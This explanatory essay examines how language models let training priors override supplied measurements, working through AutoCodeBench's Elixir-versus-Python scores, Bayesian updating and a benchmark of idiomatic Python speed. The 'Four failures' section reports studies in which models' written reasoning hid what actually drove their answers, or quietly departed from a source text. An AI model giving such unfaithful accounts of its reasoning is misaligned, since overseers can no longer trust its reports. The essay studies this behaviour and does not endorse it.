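# When language models explain measurements by what they learned in training: the case of programming languages and paradigms

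## What does it mean for a model to explain a result from its training instead of from the data?

A large language model learns to write from a very large body of text, and it also picks up explanations from that text, such as why a car will not start or why programs in one language run faster than programs in another. When people give the model new measurements and ask what caused them, its answer can draw on the measurements, on the explanations that were common in training, or on both. Usually the two agree, and nobody needs to know which one the model used. Sometimes they conflict, and the model gives the familiar explanation anyway.

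Suppose a programmer pastes a small table into a chat window with the running times of two programs that do the same job. The one in a functional style took 1.2 seconds and the other took 2.0. The programmer asks what accounts for the difference, and the model replies that functional code avoids changing data in place, so it has to make copies, which slows it down. That is a reasonable generalisation, but the functional program was faster here, so the model has explained a result that did not occur.

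A model's *prior* is the answer it tends to give to a question before it sees the evidence, mainly as a result of training. *Supplied evidence* is any measurements, tables, logs or documents in the model's input. An *attribution* is a claim that a particular factor caused a measured difference. An *override* occurs when the prior determines the model's answer even though the supplied evidence clearly supports a different one, as happened in the programmer's case.

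*What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025) traces a model's stock explanations to human writing, which is full of causal connectives such as "because" and "therefore" and of explanations for common events. Given a description of car trouble, a model names the battery because many past explanations of car trouble did, and this is a good answer for an ordinary car. In less common situations, the same process can yield a confident explanation that is subtly wrong. The paper also claims that the model has no real grasp of cars, but its account of stock explanations can hold whether or not that is true.

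### Paradigms, types and benchmark scores

A programming paradigm is a broad style of organising programs. Imperative programming uses commands that change stored values step by step. Object-oriented programming groups data with the operations that act on it. Functional programming builds a program by applying and combining functions, usually without altering existing data. Many languages permit several styles, so "a functional language" generally means one that encourages the functional style, as Haskell and Clojure do.

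Programming languages also differ in when they check types, which are categories of values such as whole numbers or text. A statically typed language (Java, Rust, Haskell) checks before the program runs that each operation will receive values of a suitable type. A dynamically typed language (Python, JavaScript, Clojure) checks this while the program runs. Programmers have argued for decades about which design gives faster or more reliable software, and a model trained on their writing has learned those arguments.

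Benchmarks are supposed to bring measurement to such arguments. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) treat a benchmark as a task and a metric that together represent some phenomenon. If the phenomenon is the speed of programs, the task is to run them and the metric is running time in seconds. If it is the coding ability of language models, the task is to write programs and the usual metric is *Pass@1*, the share of problems a model solves with its first submitted answer.

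HumanEval, which *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) introduced, is a well-known example. As *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) describes it, HumanEval has 164 hand-written Python problems, and an answer counts as correct only if it passes every hidden test. The general metric, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If a model makes n attempts at a problem and c of them pass, the estimate for that problem is

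1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With k = 1 this reduces to c/n, and the benchmark score is the average over all problems.

That average depends heavily on which problems are in the set. The 2021 paper shows three HumanEval problems that Codex-12B had a 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005 chance of passing in a single attempt. If a benchmark covers many languages and its Haskell problems are easier than its Java ones, the model will score higher in Haskell even if it writes both equally well. Difficulty is then a *confounder*, a factor that differs along with the supposed cause and could itself produce the measured difference. It could also explain the high scores of functional languages on AutoCodeBench, which is a multi-language benchmark.

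### How far evidence should move a belief

Bayes' rule gives the standard answer. In its odds form it reads:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true ÷ probability of the evidence if it is false)

Suppose a functional program ran slower than an imperative one, and a model assigns an 80% probability, or odds of 4 to 1, to the paradigm being the cause. Somebody then rewrites the functional program in the same style but with the library the imperative program uses, and the difference in speed disappears. Suppose this would happen 6% of the time if the paradigm were the cause, through luck or a bad measurement, and 60% of the time if it were not. The result is ten times more likely if the paradigm is not the cause, so the odds drop from 4 to 0.4, which is a probability of 0.4 / 1.4, or about 29%.

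A model can reasonably start at 80%, because that may be a fair summary of past experience, but staying at 80% after seeing the data is an error. A model that started at odds of 40 to 1 (about 98%), however, would be right to finish at 4 to 1, which is 80%. We therefore can't judge the final answer without knowing where the model started, or at least how far it moved.

Current models can do this arithmetic when someone specifies the whole problem. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) had models classify invented proteins from experimental results, given the prior and the distributions behind each result. Newer models that reasoned step by step came close to exact answers on the problems that have a closed formula, and Gemini 2.5 Pro handled the harder ones once it could write and run code. When models didn't reason step by step, their probabilities were far from correct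 after a few experiments. In an earlier test, *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025), all the models updated their probabilities less than the theorem required, though larger models followed it more closely.

The protein result doesn't show that models avoid the error in the programmer's chat. The protein test supplied the probability of the data under each possible cause, which programmers don't do when they paste in a benchmark table. The proteins were also invented, so models had learned no competing explanation for them in training, whereas they have learned several for results about functional programming.

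### When the prior deserves to win

Some tables are wrong, or correct but misleading, and a reader with no prior expectations would accept them. An influential ranking of programming languages by energy use and speed listed TypeScript as 7.1 times slower than JavaScript. Anyone who knows the two languages should doubt this, because TypeScript is JavaScript with static types added, every valid JavaScript program is also a valid TypeScript program, and both run on the same underlying system.

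*It's Not Easy Being Green* (van Kempen, Kwon and colleagues, 2024) examined the programs behind the ranking and found that the gap between TypeScript and JavaScript came mainly from parallelism. On one task, drawing a fractal, the TypeScript program was 21 times slower, but it ran on a single core while the JavaScript program used 28 on average. After minor edits to four of the JavaScript programs, the whole set compiled as TypeScript and ran equally fast in either language. The same ranking had C++ 56% slower than C, entirely because the C++ program for one text-searching task used a slower library. A model that relied on the table and blamed static typing for TypeScript's poor result would have given an explanation that fit the evidence but was wrong.

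A small gap between benchmark results may also be ordinary noise. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so readers often cannot tell whether a small gap is real.

Bayes' rule already accounts for such doubts, which weaken the evidence without cancelling it. In the example of the rewritten program, suppose that half of all such comparisons are worthless and show a vanished gap 30% of the time whatever the truth. The probability of the evidence is then 45% if the paradigm is not the cause (the average of 60 and 30) and 18% if it is (the average of 6 and 30). The ratio falls from 10 to 2.5, so the belief that the paradigm is the cause should fall from 80% only to about 62%.

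Pham and Tran (2026) argue in *Don't Pick a Winner* that models answering from retrieved documents should not have a fixed policy of trusting either the documents or their own memory. They cite a search engine that in May 2024 advised people to put glue in pizza sauce, faithfully repeating a joke from a forum thread. A system that always follows the documents does badly when they are unreliable, and one that always follows its memory has the opposite weakness. Noticing a conflict does not help much either, because the size of the disagreement does not indicate which side is right. Models sometimes discard their priors quickly, though. In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), reasoning models' stated beliefs changed most at the first step, which suggests that the first data overwrote most of their prior beliefs.

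So reliance on a prior is often reasonable. It becomes an error when the model presents its explanation as an account of the data but would have given the same explanation had the data been reversed. *Fake Explanations* retells an old classroom story in which people make this error. A physics instructor put a metal plate beside a radiator and let the students feel it. The side near the radiator was cool and the far side was warm, because the instructor had turned the plate around before the students came in. Not knowing this, they proposed air currents, strange metals, or "heat conduction". Heat conduction predicts a warm near side, so if the students would also use it to explain a cool one, it does not explain either result.

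Some readers of the essay defended the students, fairly pointing out that they were only doing what classrooms reward and that heat conduction, unlike magic, has equations. But the equations help only someone who applies them, and anyone who had applied them would have noticed that something was wrong.

The reversal criterion needs a qualification, because a model that judges a table to be worthless will also keep its view when the numbers are reversed, and it may be right to. But it should then say that the measurements look unreliable and give a reason, such as that the TypeScript programs ran on one core, rather than cite the table as support. In the programmer's chat, the model gave no such reason and showed no sign of having noticed a conflict.

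### Four failures that look alike

A wrong explanation of a table can come about in quite different ways.

The model may have learned something false in training. It would then give the wrong answer even without a table, when there is no data for its memory to override. This is fairly common. When Pham and Tran asked Qwen3.5-35B-A3B factual questions without any document, it got 43.4% right and 44.6% wrong.

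A model's training may also lead it to misread the data. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) reports a clear case from ordinary use. A user's script contained a function, randomNum(max, min), which multiplied a random fraction by its first input, rounded down and added the second. Called with 10 and 2, it returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but the model Gemma-3-27B put the range at 2 to 9. It misstated the range in 26 of 30 attempts, and in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the inputs a and b. The original names suggested a conventional function, and the model described that function instead of the one in the script.

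A model can also read the data correctly but give them too little weight. *MWE-ECL* (2026) tests phrases whose literal or figurative sense depends on distant context. When that context conflicted with the default reading, DeepSeek V4 Pro could retrieve it in 98.9% of cases but used it to correct the reading in only 80.6%.

Finally, the stated explanation may leave out what drove the answer. A *faithful explanation* reports what led the model to its answer, and many explanations do not. According to *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026), reordering the options in multiple-choice questions cut models' accuracy by up to 36% in one experiment, yet the models' written reasoning never mentioned the order and justified whichever option they had picked. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that two models from early 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, acknowledged the hints that had influenced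 their answers 25% and 39% of the time, respectively. This failure can occur alongside any of the others, and even when the answer is correct.

A reader may see the same sentence about slow functional code in all of these cases. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) documents the problem on tasks that required models to stay faithful to a source text. Before Claude Sonnet departed from the source, its reasoning typically included an argument that the source was misinformation. When GPT-4o departed from the source, its reasoning was most often about the structure of the document and never mentioned the departure.

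A few questions can help separate these cases. Asking the model about functional code without showing it the table will reveal a false belief, and asking which program finished first will reveal a misreading. If the model names the right program but still explains why that program was slow, it is probably giving its training too much weight relative to the data. An unreported cause is harder to detect, because asking the model again only produces another report. The test is to change the input, for example by swapping the two running times, and see whether the explanation changes too.

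### Predicting a result and explaining it

A model that forecasts benchmark results well may still be wrong about their causes. *To Explain or to Predict?* (Shmueli, 2010) reserves "explaining" for causal explanation and uses "predicting" for working out the values of new observations. Even in simple statistics, a model can do one well and the other badly. The expected error of a prediction is the sum of variation that no model could remove, the square of the model's bias (how far its form departs from the truth), and the instability that comes from fitting it to a limited sample. Shmueli shows that a model with the wrong form sometimes predicts better than the correct one, which can happen if it is stable enough to outweigh its bias.

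Someone who blamed static typing for TypeScript's slow times in the ranking would have correctly predicted another poor result from rerunning the same programs on the same machine. The explanation would have failed only when someone changed the programs but kept the static typing.

Good forecasts are therefore weak evidence that a model's explanations are free of its prior. *LUCA* (2026), a benchmark built on simulated organisms, included a version in which the designers flipped the sign of every interaction, so that knowledge of real biology would mislead the models. Six of the seven language models predicted the inverted organism's behaviour about as well as the normal one's, and the seventh did better on the inverted one. This is good evidence that the models' predictions in this setting did not rely on textbook biology. But the paper acknowledges that the result leaves open whether priors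 affect diagnosis, which means working out what has gone wrong in an organism and is much closer to what the programmer was asking for.

Karvonen and colleagues use a more demanding test of prediction, judging an explanation by whether it helps someone foresee what will happen when a particular thing changes. "The parameter names misled the model" implied that new names would remove the error, and the new names nearly did. "Functional code is slow because it copies data" also implies that a version of the program that copies less should run faster, and that the functional program in the table should not have finished first.

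## Do functional languages score higher because they are functional? A worked case

AutoCodeBench, a benchmark from the Chinese technology company Tencent, tests how well language models write code in 20 programming languages. Chou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *AutoCodeBench*, ran more than 30 models on its 3,920 problems, just under 200 per language. At least one model solved 97.5% of the problems in Elixir, a functional language, but only 63.3% of those in Python. (A 2026 version of the paper covers a somewhat different set of models, so its figures differ slightly. The scores here come from the 2025 version except where noted.)

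The 97.5% figure is generous because it counts a problem as solved if any model got it right, but the gap also appears in the Pass@1 scores of individual models. Claude Opus 4, which had the highest average, solved 80.3% of the Elixir problems and 40.3% of the Python ones. DeepSeek-R1-0528 solved 77.3% and 38.8%. With about 200 problems per language, luck in the choice of problems would typically move a score by three or four points, so it doesn't explain a gap of almost 40. asianfilm, a member of the Elixir forum, summarised the paper as finding that models perform twice as well in Elixir as in Python or JavaScript, which is a fair description of these scores but doesn't explain what caused them.

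### The argument from functional design

The essay *Grace Hopper's Revenge* credits Elixir's result to functional design. *Why Elixir is the best language for AI*, by Dashbit, a software company whose staff help develop Elixir, gives a fuller argument. It begins with immutability, which means that a program cannot alter a piece of data once it exists. In a typical object-oriented program, one line may fetch a project's manager and the next may update the project's version. The update can also change the manager without any sign of it in those two lines, so a reader has to look up how both operations work. In Elixir, a function that updates data must return the result as a new value, so the reader can see from the call what may have changed. Dashbit argues that this "local reasoning" helps models as well as people, because they need less of the program in view at once.

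The essay gives two further reasons. Elixir keeps documentation separate from code comments, and programmers can run the documentation's examples as tests, so the examples a model learns from are likely to be correct. The language has also been very stable. Version 1.0 came out in 2014 and Elixir is still on version 1, so code from ten years ago generally still works and a model sees little outdated material that could mislead it.

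These arguments are sensible and the mechanisms may well be real, but it is less clear that they explain the scores on this benchmark. Local reasoning should matter most in a large program with many interacting parts, whereas each AutoCodeBench problem requires only a short, self-contained piece of code. A fairer test would use the 1,622 problems that require several distinct functions or classes. If immutability helps, Elixir's lead should be larger on those problems, but Chou and colleagues report those results by model, not by language.

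An imperative language could also be well documented and stable, so these features support a claim about Elixir better than a claim about functional languages. Dashbit also argues that Elixir's tools suit coding agents, which revise their work over many steps, but admits it has no measurements to support this.

### The other languages in the table

If functional design raised scores, other functional languages should do well too. Scala, which combines functional and object-oriented programming, scores 77.4% on the any-model measure, close to the average of 74.8%. Kotlin (89.5%) and C# (88.4%), which are mainly object-oriented, score much higher, and C++ (74.7%) scores slightly lower. Rust's result is especially hard to explain if immutability raises scores. Its variables are immutable by default, and its compiler strictly limits which parts of a program can change shared data, but it scores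 61.3%, below Python.

The best evidence that functional design raises scores is Racket, a descendant of Lisp that encourages a functional style, which scores 88.3%. Elixir, Racket and Scala together average 87.7%, about 16 points above the 71.8% average for the other 17 languages. But Racket's advantage depends on the model. OpenAI's o4-mini solved 45.4% of the Racket problems, less than its average of 50.0% across all languages, and GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash also did worse in Racket than their own averages. All three did far better than average in Elixir. If the functional style itself produced the advantage, it should not disappear when the model changes.

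So the functional reading rests mostly on Elixir, the language it was supposed to explain.

### Where the problems came from

The Elixir and Python scores come from different problems. To make a Python problem, Chou and colleagues had a model, DeepSeek-V3-0324, turn a piece of real code into a complete solution with test inputs. They ran the solution to get the correct outputs, and the model then wrote a matching problem statement. They made the C++, Java, JavaScript, Go and Shell problems the same way.

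For the other 14 languages, they judged the available code too scarce and too uniform, so they translated leftover problems from the first six languages. The Elixir problems are translations of Python problems left out of the Python set. The table below groups the languages by the source of their problems and shows the share of problems that at least one model solved.

| Original language | Languages with problems translated from it |
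|---|---|
| Python (63.3%) | Elixir (97.5%), Racket (88.3%), Ruby (79.5%), Julia (78.0%), Swift (78.0%), R (74.2%) |
| Java (78.7%) | Kotlin (89.5%), C# (88.4%), Dart (78.0%), Scala (77.4%) |
| C++ (74.7%) | Rust (61.3%) |
| Shell (70.7%) | Perl (64.5%) |
| JavaScript (59.2%) | TypeScript (61.3%), PHP (52.8%) |
| Go (69.1%) | none |

The six languages whose problems were translated from Python all score at least ten points higher than Python. They include Ruby and Swift, which are not mainly functional. Among the four whose problems were translated from Java, Scala is the most functional and has the lowest score. The scores of the translated languages also split more cleanly by source language than by paradigm. The ten languages with problems from Python or Java all score above 74%, while the other four score below 65%.

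This pattern could also mislead, because with only 14 translated languages it is easy to find some grouping that separates high scores from low ones. Even so, it shows that the origin of the problems is a serious confounder.

### How a weak filter leaves easy problems in

Chou and colleagues wanted a difficult benchmark, so they had a moderately capable model, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, try each problem ten times, and they discarded the problem if all ten attempts passed. If the model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance of discarding the problem is p¹⁰, which is 90% when p is 0.99, 35% when p is 0.9 and 11% when p is 0.8. Suppose the model can work out the solution to a simple problem but makes a syntax error one time in five because it was trained on little Elixir. The problem will then probably stay in the Elixir set, even though its Python equivalent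 would have been discarded. The Elixir set will therefore be easier than the Python set for a stronger model that rarely makes such errors.

Chou and colleagues suggest this explanation themselves. They compared several leading models on four popular languages (Python, C++, Java and C#) and four "low-resource" languages, which have less code for models to learn from (Racket, Shell, Elixir and TypeScript). The models' average scores ranged from 50.4% to 53.8% on the popular languages and from 45.3% to 62.0% on the low-resource ones. They say that top models do much better on low-resource languages, "likely" because the filter model was too weak in those languages to remove the simple problems. The later conference version, *AutoCodeBench* (Chou, Liu and colleagues, 2026), gives the same explanation without the "likely".

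The remark fits Elixir and Racket better than it fits the whole group. Claude Opus 4, at the top of both ranges, scored 51.6% in Shell and 47.2% in TypeScript, both below its 53.8% average for the popular languages. Gemini 2.5 Flash, at the bottom of both ranges, did worse on the low-resource group than on the popular one.

Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, a model far weaker than the leading ones, solved 35.4% of the Elixir problems and 12.2% of the Python ones. This would be surprising if weak models could not write Elixir. It fits a milder version of the explanation, in which the filter model could often solve the simple Elixir problems but not ten times out of ten. It also fits the explanation that Elixir is an easy language for models, so this result doesn't distinguish between the two.

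### What the filter does not explain

The filter could account for a lead of roughly 20 points for Elixir if it removed no Elixir problems and those problems were otherwise like the rest. This estimate comes from a sample of 3,600 problems in the six original languages, where removing the easy problems lowered the scores of five models by between 18 and 23 points. The paper gives the share of problems removed only for Python, where it was 25.1%.

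For some models, that is most of the gap. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 68.7% in Elixir and averaged 43.4% across the six original languages, a lead of 25 points. But o3 led by 38 points, about twice what the filter took off its scores in the sample. Even if the filter did not work at all, much of o3's lead would remain unexplained, unless the Elixir problems were easier before filtering.

The Elixir problems may have been easier, either because translation simplified some of them or because simple problems were more likely to survive it. Any such effect varied by language, because the translated problems in Rust, PHP, Perl and TypeScript proved hard. The C# result is also hard to explain. The paper counts C# as a popular language, so the filter should have worked there, but Claude Opus 4 scored 74.9% in C# and 55.9% in Java, the source of the C# problems.

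Faulty problems may have lowered Python's score and so account for part of the difference. Human annotators checked problems in the six original languages and judged 83.5% of the Python ones valid, according to Chou and colleagues. The most common fault was an incomplete description, such as one that omitted the name of a function the tests relied on. Even a capable model can't reliably pass such a problem. Nobody checked the Elixir problems this way, but since some model solved 97.5% of them, few can be impossible. Faulty problems would still not explain why Elixir has fewer of them than Python, if it does.

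Claude Opus 4's 28-point advantage in Elixir nearly disappears on AutoCodeBench-Lite, a smaller version of the benchmark. The Lite version leaves out problems that models solved fewer than twice, then keeps those with the fewest successes of the rest. Elixir shrinks from 198 problems to 61, and Claude Opus 4 scores 65.6% on them, close to its 64.5% average for all languages. In a blog post also titled *AutoCodeBench*, justinhuangai (2026) reads the shrinkage as a sign that the full Elixir set has a different mix of difficulty from the others.

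That is right, but it doesn't explain why the Elixir problems were easy for the models. The Lite version selects problems by how many models solved them, so it would remove most of Elixir's advantage whether the problems were easy in themselves or easy because they were in Elixir. To find out which, someone would have to translate the Elixir problems back into Python and run the same models on both sets.

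The functional explanation is weaker than the one based on how the benchmark was built. It predicts the wrong results for Scala and Rust, and it depends on a comparison that uses different problems for each language. The benchmark's construction could produce a substantial part of the gap through a known mechanism, but nobody has measured how much, and Elixir may still have some real advantage.

### The same problems in twelve languages

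*Multi-LCB* (Ivanova, Zadorozhny and colleagues, 2026) compared languages using a better design. It took programming contest problems from LiveCodeBench, which normally tests only Python, and asked models to solve every problem in each of 12 languages. Each program reads and prints text, so the same tests work for every language. The study ran 24 models on problems published between February and May 2025 and averaged each score over ten runs.

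Python had the highest average, at 48.2%, followed by Java and C++ at about 44%. Scala had the lowest, below 29%. The list doesn't include Elixir, Haskell or OCaml, so Scala is its only language with a strong functional tradition.

Several models appear in both benchmarks, which allows a direct comparison. The table gives the Pass@1 scores of one of them, DeepSeek-R1-0528.

| Language | AutoCodeBench (different problems) | Multi-LCB (same problems) |
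|---|---|---|
| C# | 75.4% | 61.6% |
| Kotlin | 70.0% | 66.0% |
| Ruby | 58.5% | 62.4% |
| Java | 52.7% | 67.8% |
| Scala | 51.8% | 62.3% |
| C++ | 43.6% | 68.0% |
| TypeScript | 41.2% | 58.9% |
| Python | 38.8% | 66.3% |
| Go | 38.7% | 55.0% |
| Rust | 37.2% | 63.1% |
| JavaScript | 35.9% | 64.6% |
| PHP | 28.6% | 61.6% |

The gap between the model's best and worst languages in this list is 47 points on AutoCodeBench and 13 points on Multi-LCB. C# is 37 points ahead of Python on AutoCodeBench but 5 points behind it on Multi-LCB, and the two rankings are only weakly correlated (the rank correlation is about 0.17). This strongly suggests that most of the differences between these languages on AutoCodeBench came from the problems. It isn't proof, because contest problems are a narrower kind of task, and languages might differ more on other kinds. The comparison also provides no direct evidence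 about Elixir.

Testing every language on the same problems also doesn't remove differences in how much a model was trained on each one. OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B solved 64.4% of the Multi-LCB problems in Python but 6.0% in Scala and 2.8% in Rust. This is probably because the model learned to reason mainly about Python, since other models had no such difficulty with Rust. Ivanova and colleagues suggest that unequal training explains much of Python's lead, which is plausible. They also attribute the weaker results to features of the languages, such as complicated compilation and Rust's rules about which part of a program owns a piece of data. Their experiment doesn't test this, and DeepSeek-R1-0528 did about as well in Rust as in JavaScript, which has neither feature.

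### Haskell and OCaml against Java

Another experiment points in the opposite direction from the Elixir result. Lang, Lang and colleagues (2026), in *Perish or Flourish?*, gave three OpenAI models 721 problems from the practice site LeetCode to solve in Haskell, OCaml, Scala and Java. Haskell and OCaml are more thoroughly functional than Scala, and Java was the imperative comparison. The best of the models, GPT-5 with its step-by-step reasoning switched off, produced these results:

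| Language | Solved | Did not compile |
|---|---|---|
| Haskell | 42.3% | 24.3% |
| OCaml | 52.2% | 13.7% |
| Scala | 58.4% | 9.3% |
| Java | 61.1% | 4.6% |

The more functional languages did worse, and the order was the same for GPT-4o. If the Elixir result counts as evidence that functional design helps models, this result counts as evidence against that claim. This comparison is stronger than AutoCodeBench's because the problems were the same in every language.

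Lang and colleagues call the difference a "paradigm gap", but there are problems with attributing it to paradigm. Much of the gap comes from programs that did not compile. Among those that did, GPT-5 solved about 56% of the problems in Haskell and 64% in Java, which narrows the gap from 19 points to 8. This comparison is rough, because the programs that compiled may have been for easier problems. The researchers think the compilation errors probably reflect how little Haskell and OCaml code models see in training. If so, models would have the same trouble with an imperative language they had rarely seen. LeetCode also has no starting templates for Haskell and OCaml, so the researchers generated them from the Python ones, which may have made the tasks in those languages less natural.

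It isn't clear that the models were programming functionally. The researchers searched the generated code for imperative habits, such as loops and variables that change, and found at least one in 94% of GPT-5's Scala programs, 88% of its Haskell programs and 80% of its OCaml programs. The search was crude, since in Haskell it counted heavy use of "if" expressions and of "let", which names an intermediate value, and both can appear in good functional code. Still, if models often write in another style, their scores in functional languages are a poor measure of how well they handle the functional style.

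Elixir came first on AutoCodeBench, and people cited its immutability and good documentation as reasons. If it had come last, they could have cited scarce training data. When there is a ready explanation for either result, it is easy to explain a language's score without checking how the benchmark produced it.

All of these scores come from models released in 2025 or earlier. Coding models have improved a great deal since then, so the pass rates are out of date and the gaps may have changed too. But later models in 2025 did not close the Elixir gap. In the conference version of AutoCodeBench, GPT-5 scored 84.3% in Elixir and 44.4% in Python. Some gap could persist as long as the benchmark stays the same, because improving the models doesn't fix faulty Python problems or make the Elixir set harder.

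### Who made the attribution

*Grace Hopper's Revenge* is credited to a human author, who admits a bias towards Elixir. Some readers suspected that an AI had written it, but they had no proof. The Dashbit essay is also a first-person argument, by someone who works on the language. Both essays show how easily people turn a benchmark score into a verdict on a paradigm, but they are not evidence that a language model did so. To call this an override by a model, we would need a record of a model giving the same explanation after being shown the results.

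A model given only the Elixir and Python scores would have little reason to doubt the functional explanation, and could fairly offer it as one possibility. A model given the full table would also have to account for Scala, Rust and C#, and one given the whole paper would have the translation list and the paper's remark about the filter as well. An unqualified answer about functional design would show the model's prior overriding the evidence only in the last two cases.

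## How often do coding models trust convention over measured performance?

The most direct evidence comes from Kotzbauer's *Style Conventions Override Performance Predictions in Coding LLMs*, which asked ten models to pick the faster of two equivalent Python snippets. In every pair, the version that follows Python convention was the slower one. The best model chose correctly 79.3% of the time, so convention could have misled it on at most about a fifth of the pairs. But every model was confident and almost always wrong about at least one kind of snippet.

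These figures don't measure how often models make the mistake in ordinary work. Suppose the conventional version is faster in 80% of the pairs a programmer meets. A model that always picks it will be right 80% of the time in practice but score zero on this benchmark. How bad the habit is therefore depends on how often the conventional version is slower.

### Is idiomatic Python faster?

Programmers call code idiomatic when it uses a language the way its experienced users prefer. *Automated Refactoring of Non-Idiomatic Python Code* (Midolo and Di Penta, 2025) describes twelve Python idioms. One is the list comprehension, which builds a list in a single expression instead of a loop. Another is the chained comparison, such as 0 < x < 10 instead of 0 < x and x < 10.

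Some evidence supports the belief that idiomatic code is faster. Midolo and Di Penta review earlier work in which list comprehensions generally outperformed loops on artificial snippets, and in which idioms saved time and memory in large-scale data processing. But *Faster or Slower?* (2023), which used 24,126 synthetic pairs of idiomatic and non-idiomatic code, found, in Midolo and Di Penta's summary, that an idiom can make code faster or slower depending on factors such as variable scope, the idiom's complexity and the execution path.

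In Python, a chained comparison such as `a < b < c` can run faster or slower than the longer `a < b and b < c`. Python evaluates the middle term once in the chained version and up to twice in the longer one, so chaining can save nearly half the time when the middle term is a slow function call. When it is a plain variable, chaining saves almost nothing, and the extra steps Python takes to keep the middle value can make the chained version slightly slower.

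Programmers also disagree about which idioms are faster. *Faster or Slower?* examined 101 Stack Overflow questions on the subject and found that people often argued from toy examples or their own projects, and often reached opposite conclusions. A model trained on such discussions could learn either view.

### What the 92 pairs show

Kotzbauer's pairs come from 16 families of idiom, and in each pair the idiomatic version took at least 5% longer than the other. The ten models came from five providers. Each model had to choose one version and state its confidence.

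A model that guessed would score about 50%, and one that always followed convention would score zero. The best score, which works out to 73 of the 92 pairs, is well above both, so convention clearly didn't determine that model's answers in general.

The results within families are better evidence for Kotzbauer's thesis. Every model scored near zero on at least one family, which suggests that the model was applying a wrong rule. But the families average only about six pairs, and a model that guessed at random on 16 families of six would have an 84% chance of getting no more than one pair right in at least one of them. A single bad family is therefore weak evidence. The high confidence makes guessing less likely, unless the model was equally confident about everything.

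Pairs within a family also resemble one another, so a model that has learned something false about an idiom will probably get every pair in that family wrong. Six such errors are closer to one independent error than to six.

It is less clear that the mistaken beliefs are about style. The models failed on different families, which Kotzbauer takes as a sign that each has its own style biases. But Python programmers mostly share the same conventions, and the models presumably learned them from much of the same public code. If those conventions caused the errors, we would expect the models to fail on many of the same idioms. The scattered failures are at least as consistent with each model having learned a few false claims about speed, like those that circulate on Stack Overflow.

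Kotzbauer's reading could still be right, because companies train their models differently after the initial stage and may give them different style preferences. Researchers could test this by asking each model, in a separate conversation, which version of each pair is better style. If style is responsible, a model's errors about speed should cluster on the idioms it rates most highly. The errors should also become rarer when researchers tell the model that the idiomatic version is considered bad style in this project, because that changes the style judgment without changing how fast the code runs.

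### Why a simple classifier beat the models

Kotzbauer also trained a logistic classifier, a simple statistical method that adds up weighted features and turns the total into a probability. Using 16 features of the snippets' syntax, it got 85 of the 92 pairs right (92.4%), more than any language model.

The comparison is unfair to the models because the right answer in this benchmark is always the less idiomatic version. A rule that always picked that version would score 100%. A classifier learns from labelled examples, so it could do very well here by learning to recognise idioms, without learning anything about what makes code slow. The same weights would do very badly on a set of pairs where the idiomatic version was always faster.

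Language models can also recognise idioms. When Midolo and Di Penta asked GPT-4o to rewrite ordinary Python code using particular idioms, it proposed 28.8% more rewrites than the reference set. They checked a sample of 120 methods by hand and judged 90.7% of GPT-4o's rewrites correct, against 76.8% for the reference set. A model given a single forced choice isn't told that the idiom always loses on this benchmark. A fairer comparison would show the models some solved pairs first and test them on the rest, or test both the models and the classifier on pairs where the idiom sometimes wins.

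### What pairs that agree with convention would add

Adding pairs in which the idiomatic version is faster would also help to show whether convention is what misleads the models. Suppose a model knows the answer for a share *k* of the pairs, and for the rest picks the idiomatic version with probability *s*. When the idiomatic version is slower, its accuracy is

k + (1 − k)(1 − s).

When the idiomatic version is faster, its accuracy is

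k + (1 − k)s.

The benchmark's 92 pairs are all of the first kind, and many combinations of *k* and *s* give the same score on them. The table shows three very different models that would all match the best score.

| How the model chooses | Accuracy when the idiom is slower | Accuracy when the idiom is faster |
|---|---|---|
| Knows 79% of the answers and otherwise follows convention | 79% | 100% |
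| Knows 59% and otherwise guesses | 79% | 79% |
| Knows none and picks the less idiomatic version 79% of the time | 79% | 21% |

Only the first of these models relies on convention. The second lacks information about some pairs, and the third is biased against convention, which happens to help here.

If a test includes pairs where the idiom is faster and pairs where it is slower, the model's accuracies on the two kinds add up to 1 + *k*, so the sum can be used to work out how much the model knows. If the model is more accurate when the idiom is faster, it leans towards convention. This assumes that the two kinds of pair are equally hard, which is more plausible if they use the same idioms. Chained comparisons would work well because the test's designer could make the idiom faster or slower by changing the middle term.

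Such pairs should not be hard to find, since *Faster or Slower?* found that idioms can make code faster or slower. For each comparison, the study started Python 50 times and ran the code 35 times after each start. This repetition matters because the gap may be as small as 5%, which noise can easily produce.

The low scores on particular families would remain even with these controls, and they may well reflect convention. For now, the benchmark gives good evidence that models are sometimes confidently wrong about how fast code runs, and weaker evidence that a preference for idiomatic style causes these errors.

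### Predicting a time and explaining one

In the benchmark, a model predicts which of two snippets will run faster, and the measured times are used only to score its answer. Because the model doesn't see those times, a wrong answer reveals a mistaken prior rather than a decision to override the measurements.

The same model might do better when given the measured times. If told that a chained comparison took 52 nanoseconds and the longer version took 48, it may accept the result and give either a sensible reason or a bad one. It may also explain why chained comparisons are fast, as though the numbers were reversed. Prediction scores don't show which of these will happen, but they can identify idioms worth testing, because it is easiest to see a model's prior override a measurement when the prior is both strong and wrong.

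### What assistants said about static typing

Kotzbauer's pairs concern small choices within one language. An older study, *Exploring the Evidence-Based Beliefs of LLM-Based Programming Assistants* (Brown and Cusati, 2024), covers broader beliefs, including one about static typing. Brown and Cusati put 17 claims from software engineering research to ChatGPT 3.5, GitHub Copilot, Gemini, Blackbox AI and Claude 3 Haiku. They first asked for ratings from one to five, but most of the assistants argued for each possible rating without choosing one, so they switched to yes-or-no questions.

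All five assistants took no clear position on whether code in statically typed languages tends to have fewer bugs. Across all the claims, the published table shows 54 answers that agreed, 9 that disagreed and 22 that took no clear position. Sorting the answers involved some judgement. Two researchers labelled them separately before settling their differences, and their agreement scored 0.398, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

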